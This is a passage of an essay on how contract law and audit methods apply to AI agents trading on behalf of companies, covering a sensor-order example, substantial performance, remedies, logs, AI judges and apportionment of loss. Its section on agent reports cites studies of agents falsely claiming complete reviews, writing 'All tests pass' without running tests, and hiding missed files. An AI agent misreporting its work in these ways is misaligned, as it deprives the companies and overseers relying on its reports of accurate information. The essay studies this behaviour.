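A chain specifies what the seller must do next. Legal rules are also needed to decide whether the buyer must accept and pay for what the seller has already done. Under the doctrine of substantial performance, someone who has done nearly everything the contract requires can collect the price, minus compensation for what is missing.

In the classic American case, *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent*, a builder put up a country house for George Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. The contract called for pipe made in Reading, Pennsylvania, but through a subcontractor's oversight much of the pipe came from other factories. By the time Kent found out, most of it was inside the walls. He refused to pay the last $3,483.46 unless the builder replaced the pipe, which would have meant demolishing parts of the house. The court ruled for the builder by four votes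 to three. Cardozo (1921) held that a builder doesn't always forfeit the price for an omission that is "both trivial and innocent". The owner could normally deduct the cost of correcting the work, unless that cost was grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Kent could deduct only the difference in value between the two kinds of pipe, which was little or nothing.

The dissenting judges thought Kent was entitled to what he had ordered, even if he had ordered it on a whim. They also doubted that the mistake was innocent. The subcontractor's foreman had checked the first 1,000 feet of pipe and then ordered more without naming the maker, and nobody checked what arrived. They regarded this as gross neglect, equivalent to an intentional breach. The distributor's agent was similarly careless when it passed on F's shipment report.

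Cardozo would not extend this leniency to a "willful transgressor", and it is hard to say who would count as one if an AI agent had chosen the pipe. Suppose an agent managing a building project deliberately orders a cheaper brand and nobody at the building company knows. The order is the company's act under the attribution rules described earlier. But if a court looked only at what the company's staff intended, as the majority in *Quoine* looked only at what people knew, the company could call the substitution innocent.

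Jacob & Youngs matters most for services and construction, where the customer can't easily return the work. The United States has a stricter rule for sales of goods. The Uniform Commercial Code, as quoted in the New York State Senate's *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery*, lets a buyer reject a delivery that fails "in any respect" to match the contract. Elsewhere, a buyer can usually end the whole contract only for a more serious failure, called a material breach. The UN convention calls it a fundamental breach and defines it as one that substantially deprives the other party of what it was entitled to expect. A breach isn't fundamental if neither the party in breach nor a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen that result.

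Strict rejection rules would be harsh if sellers could not fix the problem, so the law also gives them a right to cure. The table compares the rules for a short delivery. The American rules on cure come from the New York State Senate's *Cure by Seller of Improper Tender or Delivery; Replacement*. The American instalment rules come from CNMI Law's *Installment Contract; Breach*, as enacted in the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory.

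| Rules | Can the retailer reject the 700 sensors? | Can the distributor fix the shortfall after 10 June? |
|---|---|---|
| American, one delivery | Yes, all of them or some commercial units | Yes, with prompt notice, if it had reasonable grounds to think its delivery would be acceptable |
| American, separate instalments | Only if the shortfall substantially impairs an instalment's value and the distributor can't cure it | Generally yes, if it gives adequate assurance that it will |
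| UN convention | Only if the shortfall is a fundamental breach of the whole contract | Yes, at its own expense and without unreasonable delay or inconvenience, unless the retailer has ended the contract |

The distributor would struggle to rely on the American rule on cure, since an unchecked report from F is weak grounds for expecting the distributor's delivery to be acceptable. The fallback terms solve this problem by giving the distributor until 17 June. But under American law, an agreed remedy is normally optional for the buyer unless the contract says it is the only one. So if the distributor's agent wanted to prevent the retailer from sending back all 700 sensors, it should have made the terms exclusive.

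The 700 sensors are easy to price because the contract is divisible. Each sensor has its own price and is useful without the others. The convention reaches the same result because it lets a buyer reduce the price in proportion to the value received (CISG-online, *Art. 50 CISG*) and applies this rule to missing goods. The retailer received 70% of the value, so it owes €14,000. If the retailer were buying the sensors for one alarm system that needed all 1,000, the shortfall might be a fundamental breach. Much of the work companies give to AI agents is also hard to divide. An agent that translates seven of ten manuals has done 70% of the job, but a company may be worse off than before if an agent moves only 70% of its accounts to a new database.

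### Damages or the sensors themselves

The retailer can ask for money or for the missing sensors. Courts in common-law countries such as the United States usually award damages and order performance only when money isn't an adequate substitute. Many civil-law countries, such as Germany, treat an order to perform as an ordinary remedy. The UN convention allows a buyer to demand the goods but doesn't require a court to order delivery if it wouldn't do so under its own law. The choice hardly matters for standard sensors, because the retailer can buy them from someone else. It would matter if the distributor held the only copy of the retailer's sales records. A court would direct any order to perform at the company, which would have to get its AI agent to do so.

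Without the fallback terms, the retailer would have been entitled to the same €1,800 under the convention. A buyer that ends the contract and then makes a reasonable replacement purchase can recover the difference in price. The buyer must give notice to end the contract before it buys the replacement, so a purchasing agent that buys replacements within seconds and never sends a notice has not met the conditions. The retailer might still recover the money under the general rule on damages, but it would have to argue for it.

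That general rule covers all loss that the seller foresaw, or should have foreseen, when the parties made the contract. Suppose the retailer loses a €50,000 installation job because it is 300 sensors short. The distributor could be liable for the lost profit if the retailer's agent had mentioned the job while negotiating. Agents that explain their purchases in detail could therefore increase what the other side later owes, so the distributor might want to cap its liability.

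The buyer also has to keep its losses down. If the retailer's agent pays €40 for sensors that cost €26 elsewhere, the distributor owes only €6 on each, the difference between €26 and the €20 contract price. If the distributor's agent had warned the retailer on 1 June, the retailer could have bought replacements at €20 and would have had no extra cost to claim.

### Release and excuse

An obligation can also end without performance or compensation if the parties agree to end it or the creditor releases the debtor. Some models accept a cancellation from a person with no right to cancel, so companies may want to require releases in writing. The convention upholds such clauses in written contracts, but the retailer may lose the right to insist on writing if its conduct leads the distributor to rely on informal changes. An agent that routinely agrees to changes by chat message could therefore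 weaken the clause that its company wrote to control it.

Performance may also become impossible. Under Article 79 of the convention, a party that fails to perform doesn't owe damages if it proves that a problem beyond its control caused the failure, that it could not reasonably have been expected to take the problem into account when it made the contract, and that it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome the problem or its consequences. The distributor can't use this rule to escape liability for F's failure, because suppliers often let sellers down and other sensors were for sale.

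The convention dates from 1980 and doesn't mention AI, but we can apply the same test to a deployer whose agent stops working because its model is unavailable. An outage at the AI laboratory is beyond the deployer's control, but anyone who builds a business on an online service should expect outages, and can often overcome them by switching to another model or having an employee place the order. I therefore think an ordinary outage would rarely excuse a deployer. Nor would it often be an excuse that the developer withdrew the model after giving notice, since the deployer has time to switch. The deployer has a better argument if a government order suddenly shuts down a model that has no good substitute.

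A successful excuse lasts only as long as the impediment, so a six-hour outage cannot justify a delivery that is a week late. The excuse also protects the deployer only from paying damages, and the customer can still refuse to pay for what it didn't get. The deployer has to tell the customer about the problem within a reasonable time, or pay for losses caused by the lack of notice. If the deployer relies on the same agent to send notices, the outage may stop those too, so it needs another way to contact its customers.

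National law might treat a promise to use a particular model differently. Suppose a company agrees to analyse 10,000 documents with one named model, and the developer withdraws it halfway through. The convention would not normally apply, because this is a contract for services. Nobody can perform the contract as written. A court might release both parties from the remaining work, or decide that the model's name was incidental and a newer version will do. The companies could avoid the dispute by stating in advance which substitutes are acceptable and who bears the risk of an outage.

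### What the formal models leave out

In the chain, each obligation is either fulfilled or violated. If 299 of the 300 missing sensors arrive by 17 June, the distributor has violated the second step just as if it had sent none. We can fix this for sensors by treating each one as a separate obligation, as the formula above does. For vague legal terms, Lawniczak suggests fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. This could represent a report that is 0.8 complete, but someone would still have to choose the 0.8 and decide how much such a report is worth.

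Formal models also have no good way to represent good faith. The sample contract in Lam and Hashmi shows the problem, apparently by accident. The purchaser has to follow the supplier's price list and send its order within seven days. A later clause lets the purchaser charge the supplier $100 for every hour that the goods are not delivered if those conditions "are not met". Read literally, this lets a purchaser that never orders anything charge the supplier for not delivering, and a program that only follows the clauses would make the charge. A judge would probably assume a drafting mistake. Courts must also interpret the UN convention with regard to good faith in international trade, and the convention prevents a party from relying on a failure that it caused.

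Materiality is the hardest of these to formalise. Cardozo wrote that no formula can separate the important from the trivial, because the distinction depends on the purpose of the contract, the reason for the deviation and how cruel it would be to insist on exact performance. A language model can weigh these factors and could give a useful first opinion on whether a shortfall is serious. But the other company's model might disagree, whereas both companies can check the arithmetic of a chain.

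Companies can replace some of this judgement with numbers, for example by agreeing that 990 sensors out of 1,000 count as a full delivery. This works only for failures they think of in advance. If all 1,000 sensors arrived on time but reported temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, someone would still have to decide whether that was a trivial defect or a failure to deliver what the retailer ordered.

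## How can it be established whether an obligation was performed?

To decide whether a debtor performed an obligation, an assessor must know what the terms require, be able to test the delivery against them, and have a record of events that the debtor couldn't simply make up. If the test leaves room for judgement, both sides also need a person or program whose decision they will accept. Even in the sensor order, which seems easy to assess because it only requires counting 1,000 sensors, the distributor's agent paid for 300 that supplier F never sent.

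### Terms that a program can check

If someone has counted the units delivered, a program can compare the quantity and date with the order to check that 1,000 units were received by 10 June. It could then release the payment, as a smart contract does. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends smart contracts for work between AI agents, but notes that they cannot evaluate complex output by its meaning. An AI judge would have to read such output and give the smart contract a verdict of pass or fail.

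Suppose a family asks a travel agency's AI agent for a hotel "suitable for a family". The contract could replace this phrase with a room for four and a guest rating of at least 4 out of 5, or with the rating of an expert whom both sides have chosen, as in a travel example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026). The agency then knows in advance what it has to do, and the family can't arbitrarily refuse to pay. But the agent could meet the numerical criteria with a well-rated hotel above a nightclub, because the contract no longer protects the family against problems that nobody thought to list. And if the hotel is usable but worth less than the agency promised, a court might reduce the price, which a pass-or-fail test can't do. The parties could largely avoid these problems by checking the numerical criteria automatically and keeping the original phrase as a separate term, with a named person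 to settle disputes about it.

Even an everyday word can require judgement to apply. Users of the betting site Polymarket traded over $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. Holders of a digital token voted that it was not, as Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*

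### What agents report about their own work

The easiest record of an agent's work to obtain is the agent's own report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such reports with what the agents had done. They gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing every file in a collection, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files were small enough for each model to read them all. A program counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file.

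The agents read every file in 32.1% of 1,140 runs. They admitted missing some files in 13.3% of runs, didn't mention the missed files in 18.7%, and falsely claimed a complete review in 35.9%. Reports of incomplete reviews were therefore misleading 80.4% of the time, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read every file. But the rates probably don't apply to ordinary work, since they built large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

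Delegation didn't make the reports more honest. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts itself. Agents with subagents were more likely to read every file, but when they missed some, they failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of those runs, depending on the model.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. The final report mentioned only 9.4% of the agent's actions. Leaving actions out is not a fault in itself, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report that listed them all would be as long as the log. But a reader can't reconstruct the work from the report. A model given only the report scored 0.20 when it tried, on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

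Some of the claims were also unsupported. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work they had done. Supplier F's agent might have made this mistake if it planned to ship 400 sensors, found only 100, and wrote its report from the plan.

An agent can also do the work and still fail to deliver it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that finished a software change, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but had uploaded the change to the wrong place.

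Reports about other agents can be just as unreliable. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that explained an unfinished decision by listing four functions that had not sent it their records. The list included marketing, but the coordinator had never messaged the marketing agent, so anyone who relied on the report would have wrongly blamed that agent.

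### What an audit record has to contain

An assessor therefore needs a log that the agent doesn't write itself. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what such a log must contain. They write the result of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

and give each item its own measures.

| Item | The auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary details kept for each |
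| c, the context | In what circumstances? | Share of phases in the log, such as retries, approvals and handovers; amount of activity missing |
| ν, compliance | Did it follow the rule? | Share of rules that the log can decide; delay before a breach becomes detectable |
| r, responsibility | Who was behind it? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person or company that started them; average length of chain recovered |
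| σ, integrity | Can we trust the log? | Protection level from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

Suppose the distributor's agent takes ten relevant actions, such as placing orders and making payments, and the log contains nine of them. The log's action coverage is 90%. If each entry should have five details but has only four, the log's record fidelity is 80%. We need both measures because a log that lists every payment without its amount has perfect action coverage but is nearly useless. A log that omits one phase in ten could be missing one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also measure the size of the gap.

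Checking a log against a rule can show that the rule was followed, that it was violated, or that the question is undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a detail missing from all the relevant entries, no matter how many events the log covers. For example, the distributor might have a rule against paying a supplier until someone else has confirmed the shipment. If the log records "shipment confirmed" but not who confirmed it, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule.

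At integrity level 0, anyone with access can change the log unnoticed. Level 1 prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At level 2, each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a later change breaks the sequence. Level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. A company that signs its log only after a dispute begins can't prove that nobody altered it earlier.

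This needn't slow an agent down much. A tool from the same research group, which inspects each action before it happens and keeps level 3 records, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But it reliably records only the immediate actor, not the whole delegation chain. The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check, and nobody has yet used it for a complete audit of a working system. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several companies that each hold part of a record, as in the sensor order, could reach a joint verdict.

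### When the agent doesn't know what it did

An honest agent may not know whether it performed its obligation. Suppose the distributor's agent orders 400 sensors from F and the connection drops before F replies. The order may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or F may have received it and only the reply was lost. If the agent orders again, the distributor could have to pay for 800 sensors, but if it doesn't, there may be no order at all.

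Li (2026) simulated failures like these in 25,930 runs with nine models in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. When only the reply was lost, the leading models acted twice in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether the first action had gone through before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they acted twice in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent a second request before the first one arrived.

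Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the maximum delay. Li proves this by comparing a lost request with a slow one. An agent that always finishes the job has to resend a lost request at some point. Until a slow request takes effect, the agent can't distinguish it from a lost one, so if the delay is longer than the agent waits, it will resend the request and the action will happen twice. In a test with delays of up to two hours, agents whose software made them wait an hour still acted twice in 16% of runs.

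A better remedy is an idempotency key, a reference number that lets a service recognise and ignore a repeated request. When every service in the simulation accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None occurred in the 432 cases where an agent resent a delayed request with its original key. F could offer the same protection by treating two orders with the same order number as one.

The agent must still use the right key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. It retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models chose the valid key every time.

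The agents' reports did not help identify duplicate actions. Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had acted twice. The leading models made fewer duplicates when they could not look up the first action, because they usually asked a human instead.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, built a system at Huawei that keeps uncertain obligations open. If a device replies that it has accepted a command, the system records the reply but doesn't treat it as proof that the command worked. It then looks for evidence of the effect:

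- If the evidence shows that the action worked, the system closes the obligation.
- If it shows that the action failed, the agent may retry, provided the rules for that device allow it and it has retries left.
- If the evidence is missing or inconclusive, the agent may only look again or stop.

The agent can't remove an open obligation by changing its plan or switching to another provider. The system also distinguishes an action that failed from one that worked but was later undone. If someone closes a cabinet the agent opened, the agent may open it again without using up a retry.

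The Huawei researchers prove that if an agent can never learn whether its action worked, no system can guarantee all three of avoiding false claims of completion, avoiding duplicate actions and eventually finishing the task. Their system does not guarantee that tasks will be finished. In three simulated household tasks, an agent put an object away but never received confirmation. The system blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, and the agents stopped with the tasks unfinished.

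In a comparison across 17 simulated situations, the system completed all 14 tasks it was supposed to complete, with adequate evidence and no improper repetition. Three other methods each completed between 9 and 12, and improperly repeated actions between 7 and 11 times. However, the researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods, and the requests came from a script rather than a language model.

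For a contract, "open" describes only what the agent knows. If the distributor's agent can't tell on 10 June whether the sensors have arrived, the distributor has still either performed or broken its promise. The agent should probably tell the retailer that it doesn't know, so that the retailer can check its own warehouse.

### How reliable are AI judges?

Someone still has to compare the evidence with the terms, and companies might want an AI model to do this because it is quick and cheap. The most encouraging results come from disputes like the one about Zelenskyy's suit. Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The three best agreed with the official outcome in 88% to 90% of cases, and the other two in 71% and 78%. The models were told to use only information from before the final decision, but they could search the web, so some may have found the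 answer. The official outcomes were also decided by vote and could be wrong, so matching them doesn't show that a model was right.

AI judges did much worse at detecting false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how well five of them could tell an agent's false successes from its real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one benchmark, none scored above 0.65, even with a full description of the task. They tended to take a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished.

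AI judges also tend to be lenient. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims against the logs by hand, they found support for 36%, while an AI judge accepted 67%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges sometimes accept partly finished work or overlook a requirement such as a specific date or quantity. That is a serious weakness for sales contracts, where a program could check the date or quantity without error.

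More capable agents may make the problem worse. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), judges accepted failed work more often when it came from stronger agents, whose failures looked more convincing. Better judges could offset this, and some of the judges in these studies are well behind the best current models. But a company that upgrades its agents without upgrading its judge could catch fewer failures.

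What a judge is asked to decide also matters. *EVIDENT* (2026) found that AI judges and people rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed a task, but disagreed more often about whether the evidence supported the agent's claims, which is often the main issue in a contract dispute.

### Supplier F's shipment report

F's agent may have made an honest mistake. It may have asked F's warehouse system to send 400 sensors, received the reply "accepted" and reported them as shipped. Several records could have revealed the mistake. Suppose the agent sent its report on 1 June and 400 sensors weigh 20 kg.

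| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment report | F and the distributor | 400 shipped | 1 June |
| Warehouse log | F | 100 packed | 1 June |
| Carrier's collection record | The carrier and F | A 5 kg parcel | 1 June |
| Count on arrival | The retailer | 700 in total | By 10 June |

The carrier's record would have been the most useful, because it existed early enough and the carrier gained nothing by getting it wrong. The retailer's count proves that the distributor delivered too little, but it comes too late to buy replacements at €20. Unless the boxes identify their sender, it also doesn't show whether E or F was at fault.

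A perfect audit log at the distributor would not have exposed the mistake by itself. If the log included signatures, the distributor could use it to prove that F's agent sent the report, which would help in a claim against F, but not that the report was true. Automating the payment would not have helped either, because F's report was the condition for payment and a program would have released the €7,200.

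The distributor had the strongest reason to check, because it was about to pay F on the basis of the report and pass the report on to the retailer. If it had discovered the shortfall before paying, it could have paid F for 100 sensors, bought the other 300 at €20 and made €1,400 on the order. Instead it lost €5,800, a difference of €7,200. If asking the carrier costs €50, the check is worthwhile when the chance of such a mistake is above about 0.7%, or above about 2.8% if the distributor could later recover the €5,400 it overpaid F.

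The retailer had less reason to check, because the distributor had promised to cover its extra costs. It also had no contractual right to see F's records, though it could have asked the distributor for the carrier's tracking number. F could have checked most easily, by comparing its agent's report with its warehouse log, but it had little incentive to question a report that brought it full payment.

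## How can responsibility be divided among many agents?

The retailer lost €1,800 because Supplier F's agent sent a false shipment report and the distributor's agent passed it on without checking it. If either agent had done its job, the distributor could have replaced the missing sensors in time, and the retailer would have lost nothing. The retailer can claim the full €1,800 from the distributor, which is still bound by its promise after delegating the work. The distributor and F must then divide the loss, which lawyers call apportionment. Engineers face a similar question when a system of many agents fails and they have to decide which part to fix.

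### Why the obvious test isn't enough

Lawyers usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for someone's conduct. In the sensor order, this test identifies both agents as causes, because each failure was necessary for the harm. It doesn't settle how much of the loss each should bear.

The test works even less well when the loss would have happened without any one of the failures. Suppose E and F had both fallen short, and the retailer had lost a €50,000 installation job that needed all 1,000 sensors. If either supplier had delivered in full, the retailer would still have lost the job because of the other. Under the test, neither supplier caused the loss, although together they plainly did. Courts make exceptions for such cases, but they need another test to do so.

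Sometimes agents cause a problem together even though none of them fails on its own. For example, F's agent might raise its price whenever orders increase, while the distributor's agent orders more whenever prices rise, to get ahead of a shortage. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they keep pushing the price up. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan adds that perhaps nobody chose the combination of agents. One company's agent can pick another company's agent in the middle of a task, and that agent can call a third. The company that deployed the first agent may not know that the others took part.

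### Degrees of responsibility

In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that can handle dispensable causes. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that agent. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

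When E and F both fall short, someone would have to fix one supplier's failure before the other's made any difference, so each supplier has a degree of 1/2. For the €1,800 loss, k is 0 for both F's agent and the distributor's agent, so each has a degree of 1. These degrees add up to 2, so they can't be shares of a sum of money. We could scale them down to a half each, but the definition gives no basis for doing so. The result is more useful to an engineer, because it shows that fixing either agent would have prevented the loss.

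Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility that an agent should have expected to bear, given what it knew before it acted. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which one. Only that marksman is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If one shipment report in fifty is wrong, the distributor's agent has a degree of blame of 0.02 for not checking. If F's agent knew that its report was false and that half of all buyers never check, its degree of blame is 0.5. The degree of blame therefore distinguishes a liar from a careless reader, but calculating it requires evidence of what each agent knew.

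### The Shapley value

The Shapley value does divide a sum. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way for people who earn something together to split the proceeds, and it works for losses too. We need to know the loss for every combination of failures:

| Who failed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 |
| Only F's agent | €0 |
| Only the distributor's agent | €0 |
| Both | €1,800 |

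We then add the failures one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each one adds to the loss. If F's failure comes first, it adds nothing and the distributor's adds €1,800. In the other order, F's failure adds the €1,800. Each failure therefore adds €900 on average. For the lost installation job, whichever supplier's failure comes first adds the whole €50,000, so E and F would owe €25,000 each.

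The shares always add up to the total, and two parties whose failures have the same effect get the same share. The second property is questionable here, since many people would say sending a false report is worse than believing one.

The result also depends on whose failures we count. The retailer could have asked for the carrier's tracking number on 1 June. If we count this as a third failure, the loss happens only when all three parties fail, and each one's share falls to €600. Most lawyers would leave the retailer out because the contract gave it no duty to ask, but someone has to make that judgement before the calculation starts. Larger systems are also harder to calculate, because we need a loss for every combination of successes and failures. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, nearly all of them hypothetical.

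### Accountability weights

Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, bases each agent's share on how much authority it received and passed on. The delegation degree, α, is 0 if the receiving agent can only make recommendations and 1 if it acts with no review. An agent's accountability weight is the authority that reached it multiplied by the fraction it kept. For a chain with two delegations, the weights are

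w₁ = α₁ × (1 − α₂)

w₂ = α₁ × α₂

Suppose the retailer's side gives the distributor 0.9 of the authority over the order, and the distributor passes 0.8 of that to F. The distributor's weight is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and F's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Sun claims to prove that the weights in any chain add up to 1, but the weights in this chain add up to 0.90. Most of the terms in the proof cancel, leaving α₁, not 1, so the claim is true only if the first party hands over all its authority. The simplest correction is to give the first party the share it kept, 1 − α₁, which is 0.10 for the retailer's side. The €1,800 then splits into €180 for the retailer, €324 for the distributor and €1,296 for F.

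Even with this correction, the weights don't depend on what anyone did, which is a more serious problem. F would bear 72% of the loss even if it had reported its shipment correctly and the distributor's agent had misread the report. The distributor could also reduce its share to zero by giving F complete control, which is when the distributor most needs to check F's work. Sun proves an upper limit on any one agent's weight, but in this example the limit is 0.99, so it rules out very little. Sun has published a plan for testing the framework but no results yet.

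### Responsibility at the receiving end

Burgess reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in promise theory. Under his Downstream Principle, whoever receives a result is responsible for accepting it, just as a catcher decides whether to catch a ball. A receiver that doubts one provider can turn to another or use several at once. Burgess applies this to each part of an AI agent. The language model's provider is responsible for responding to a prompt, but the agent is responsible for acting on the response. If a tool returns false information, the agent should reject it. The end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the chain.

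In the sensor order, this makes the distributor responsible for accepting F's report, and the retailer responsible for accepting it from the distributor. On a strict reading, the retailer would bear its own loss. But F was probably negligent, and Burgess allows that negligence by any party might shift the balance of blame, though he doesn't say by how much.

The principle is good advice about precautions. The distributor could have protected itself by calling the carrier, and the retailer could have split its order between two distributors. But if the principle were used to divide losses, F would have little reason to report accurately, because it would be paid in full for the false report while the companies that believed it bore the losses.

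### How the methods compare with contract law

| Method | Retailer's side | Distributor | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility (not a share) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | €0 | €900 | €900 |
| Accountability weights, corrected | €180 | €324 | €1,296 |
| Downstream Principle, read strictly | €1,800 | €0 | €0 |
| Contract law, the retailer's claim | €0 | €1,800 | €0 |

Unlike all of these, contract liability depends on who promised what, not on who caused the loss. Suppose the distributor's agent had checked with the carrier, and F had bribed the carrier to confirm the false report. The distributor would have done nothing wrong, so its share under the Shapley value would fall to zero, but it would still owe the retailer €1,800 under their contract.

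The distributor could then recover anything from nothing to the full €1,800 from F, depending on F's terms and on whether the distributor should have checked the report. A causal measure could help a court or arbitrator choose a figure within that range. It could also help when the injured party has no contract with anyone in the chain, although joint and several liability would let that party collect everything from one wrongdoer and leave the wrongdoers to argue about their shares.

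### The responsibility tensor

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, try to combine causation with what each party should have known. They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

κ = Pr(harm, as events happened) − Pr(harm, with that party's relevant decisions neutralised)

A party is responsible in proportion to κ, provided that a reasonably informed actor in its role would have foreseen the harm. This objective standard prevents a company from escaping responsibility by staying ignorant. All the shares must add up to 1, so whatever the individual parties don't bear goes to an "institutional layer", such as a standards body or a marketplace that could have prevented the harm and didn't.

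The responsibility tensor is a three-way table that records these shares by party, harm and dimension. The dimensions include law, ethics and professional practice. A weighted average across the dimensions gives each party a single number. Hu and colleagues leave the choice of weights to whoever governs the deployment, so that people can see and dispute the value judgements.

For the €1,800 loss, κ is 1 for both F and the distributor, because neutralising either failure would have prevented it. Both could have foreseen the loss, so their shares are equal, but the definitions don't fix how large those shares are. F and the distributor could bear 50% each, or 40% each with the other 20% assigned to the marketplace where their agents met. Someone would have to decide how much the marketplace should have done, and nobody would have to pay its €360 share unless the marketplace agreed to or a law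 required it to.

The tensor also handles dispensable causes poorly. When E and F both fall short, neutralising either supplier's failure alone leaves the probability of losing the installation job at 100%, so κ is 0 for both and the whole loss goes to the institutional layer. The but-for test has the same flaw, which Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids.

To show how the tensor might work in practice, Hu and colleagues monitored AI agents browsing websites and learned which patterns of behaviour tended to precede failure. One warning pattern was a badly aimed search, which they attributed to the developer of the agent's search skill for not specifying where it should look. Another was leaving the site to search Google, which they attributed to the platform operator for not restricting navigation. The monitor estimated only how risky each pattern was. People still had to argue which company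 was responsible for it, and the example doesn't give each company's final share of responsibility.

### Can software find the agent at fault?

All of these methods need someone to first establish what went wrong. Researchers have tried to automate this by giving a language model, called a judge, the log of a failed run and asking which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and their best method for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

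Later benchmarks are larger, and some have answers that are known by construction. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs that had succeeded until its makers inserted a single error into each, which made them fail. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested judges on this benchmark and two others. The table shows results for judges with no special training.

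| What the judge had to find | Kind of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty step, in 30-step runs of a text-game agent | Inserted | 56–59% for three models |
| The first faulty turn | Natural | 54.5% for GPT-4.1 and for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The exact set of faulty agents | Multi-agent conversations | 20.7% for GPT-4.1 |

These results are much better than guessing. But the last row matters most for dividing responsibility, because it covers cases in which several agents may be at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, barely above the 49.2% for blaming every agent.

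Near-perfect scores can also be misleading. Xu and Gao found that a simple word-based classifier located the faulty step in all 311 text-game runs while looking at one step at a time, so it could not have compared the mistake with earlier steps. Inserting the errors had left recognizable signs. For example, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step. Judges trained on these runs scored 99.7% to 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. The untrained judges lost at most 9 points. A company that bought a judge because of its benchmark score could therefore blame the wrong step in real disputes.

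Checking what each agent did with the information it received seems to help locate the source of an error. In an example from *BLADE*, by Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the wrong answer back to the program would blame the wrong component. *BLADE* therefore examines selected handoffs and records whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. Adding these findings raised accuracy in locating the faulty step by a small amount, 2.4 to 3.4 points.

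Locating the faulty step is still much harder than naming the responsible agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this for every method it compared. This is partly because an agent usually acts many times in a run, so a judge can name the right agent but choose the wrong action.

These benchmarks mostly require a single culprit, so better accuracy would not solve apportionment. Guo and colleagues follow the usual definition, under which the decisive error is the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the sensor order, that is F's report. Their handoff check might well flag the distributor's agent for adopting an unverified claim, but the final diagnosis would still assign the whole failure to F. That diagnosis would help an engineer debug the chain but would be a poor basis for dividing €1,800.

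### The PocketOS deletion

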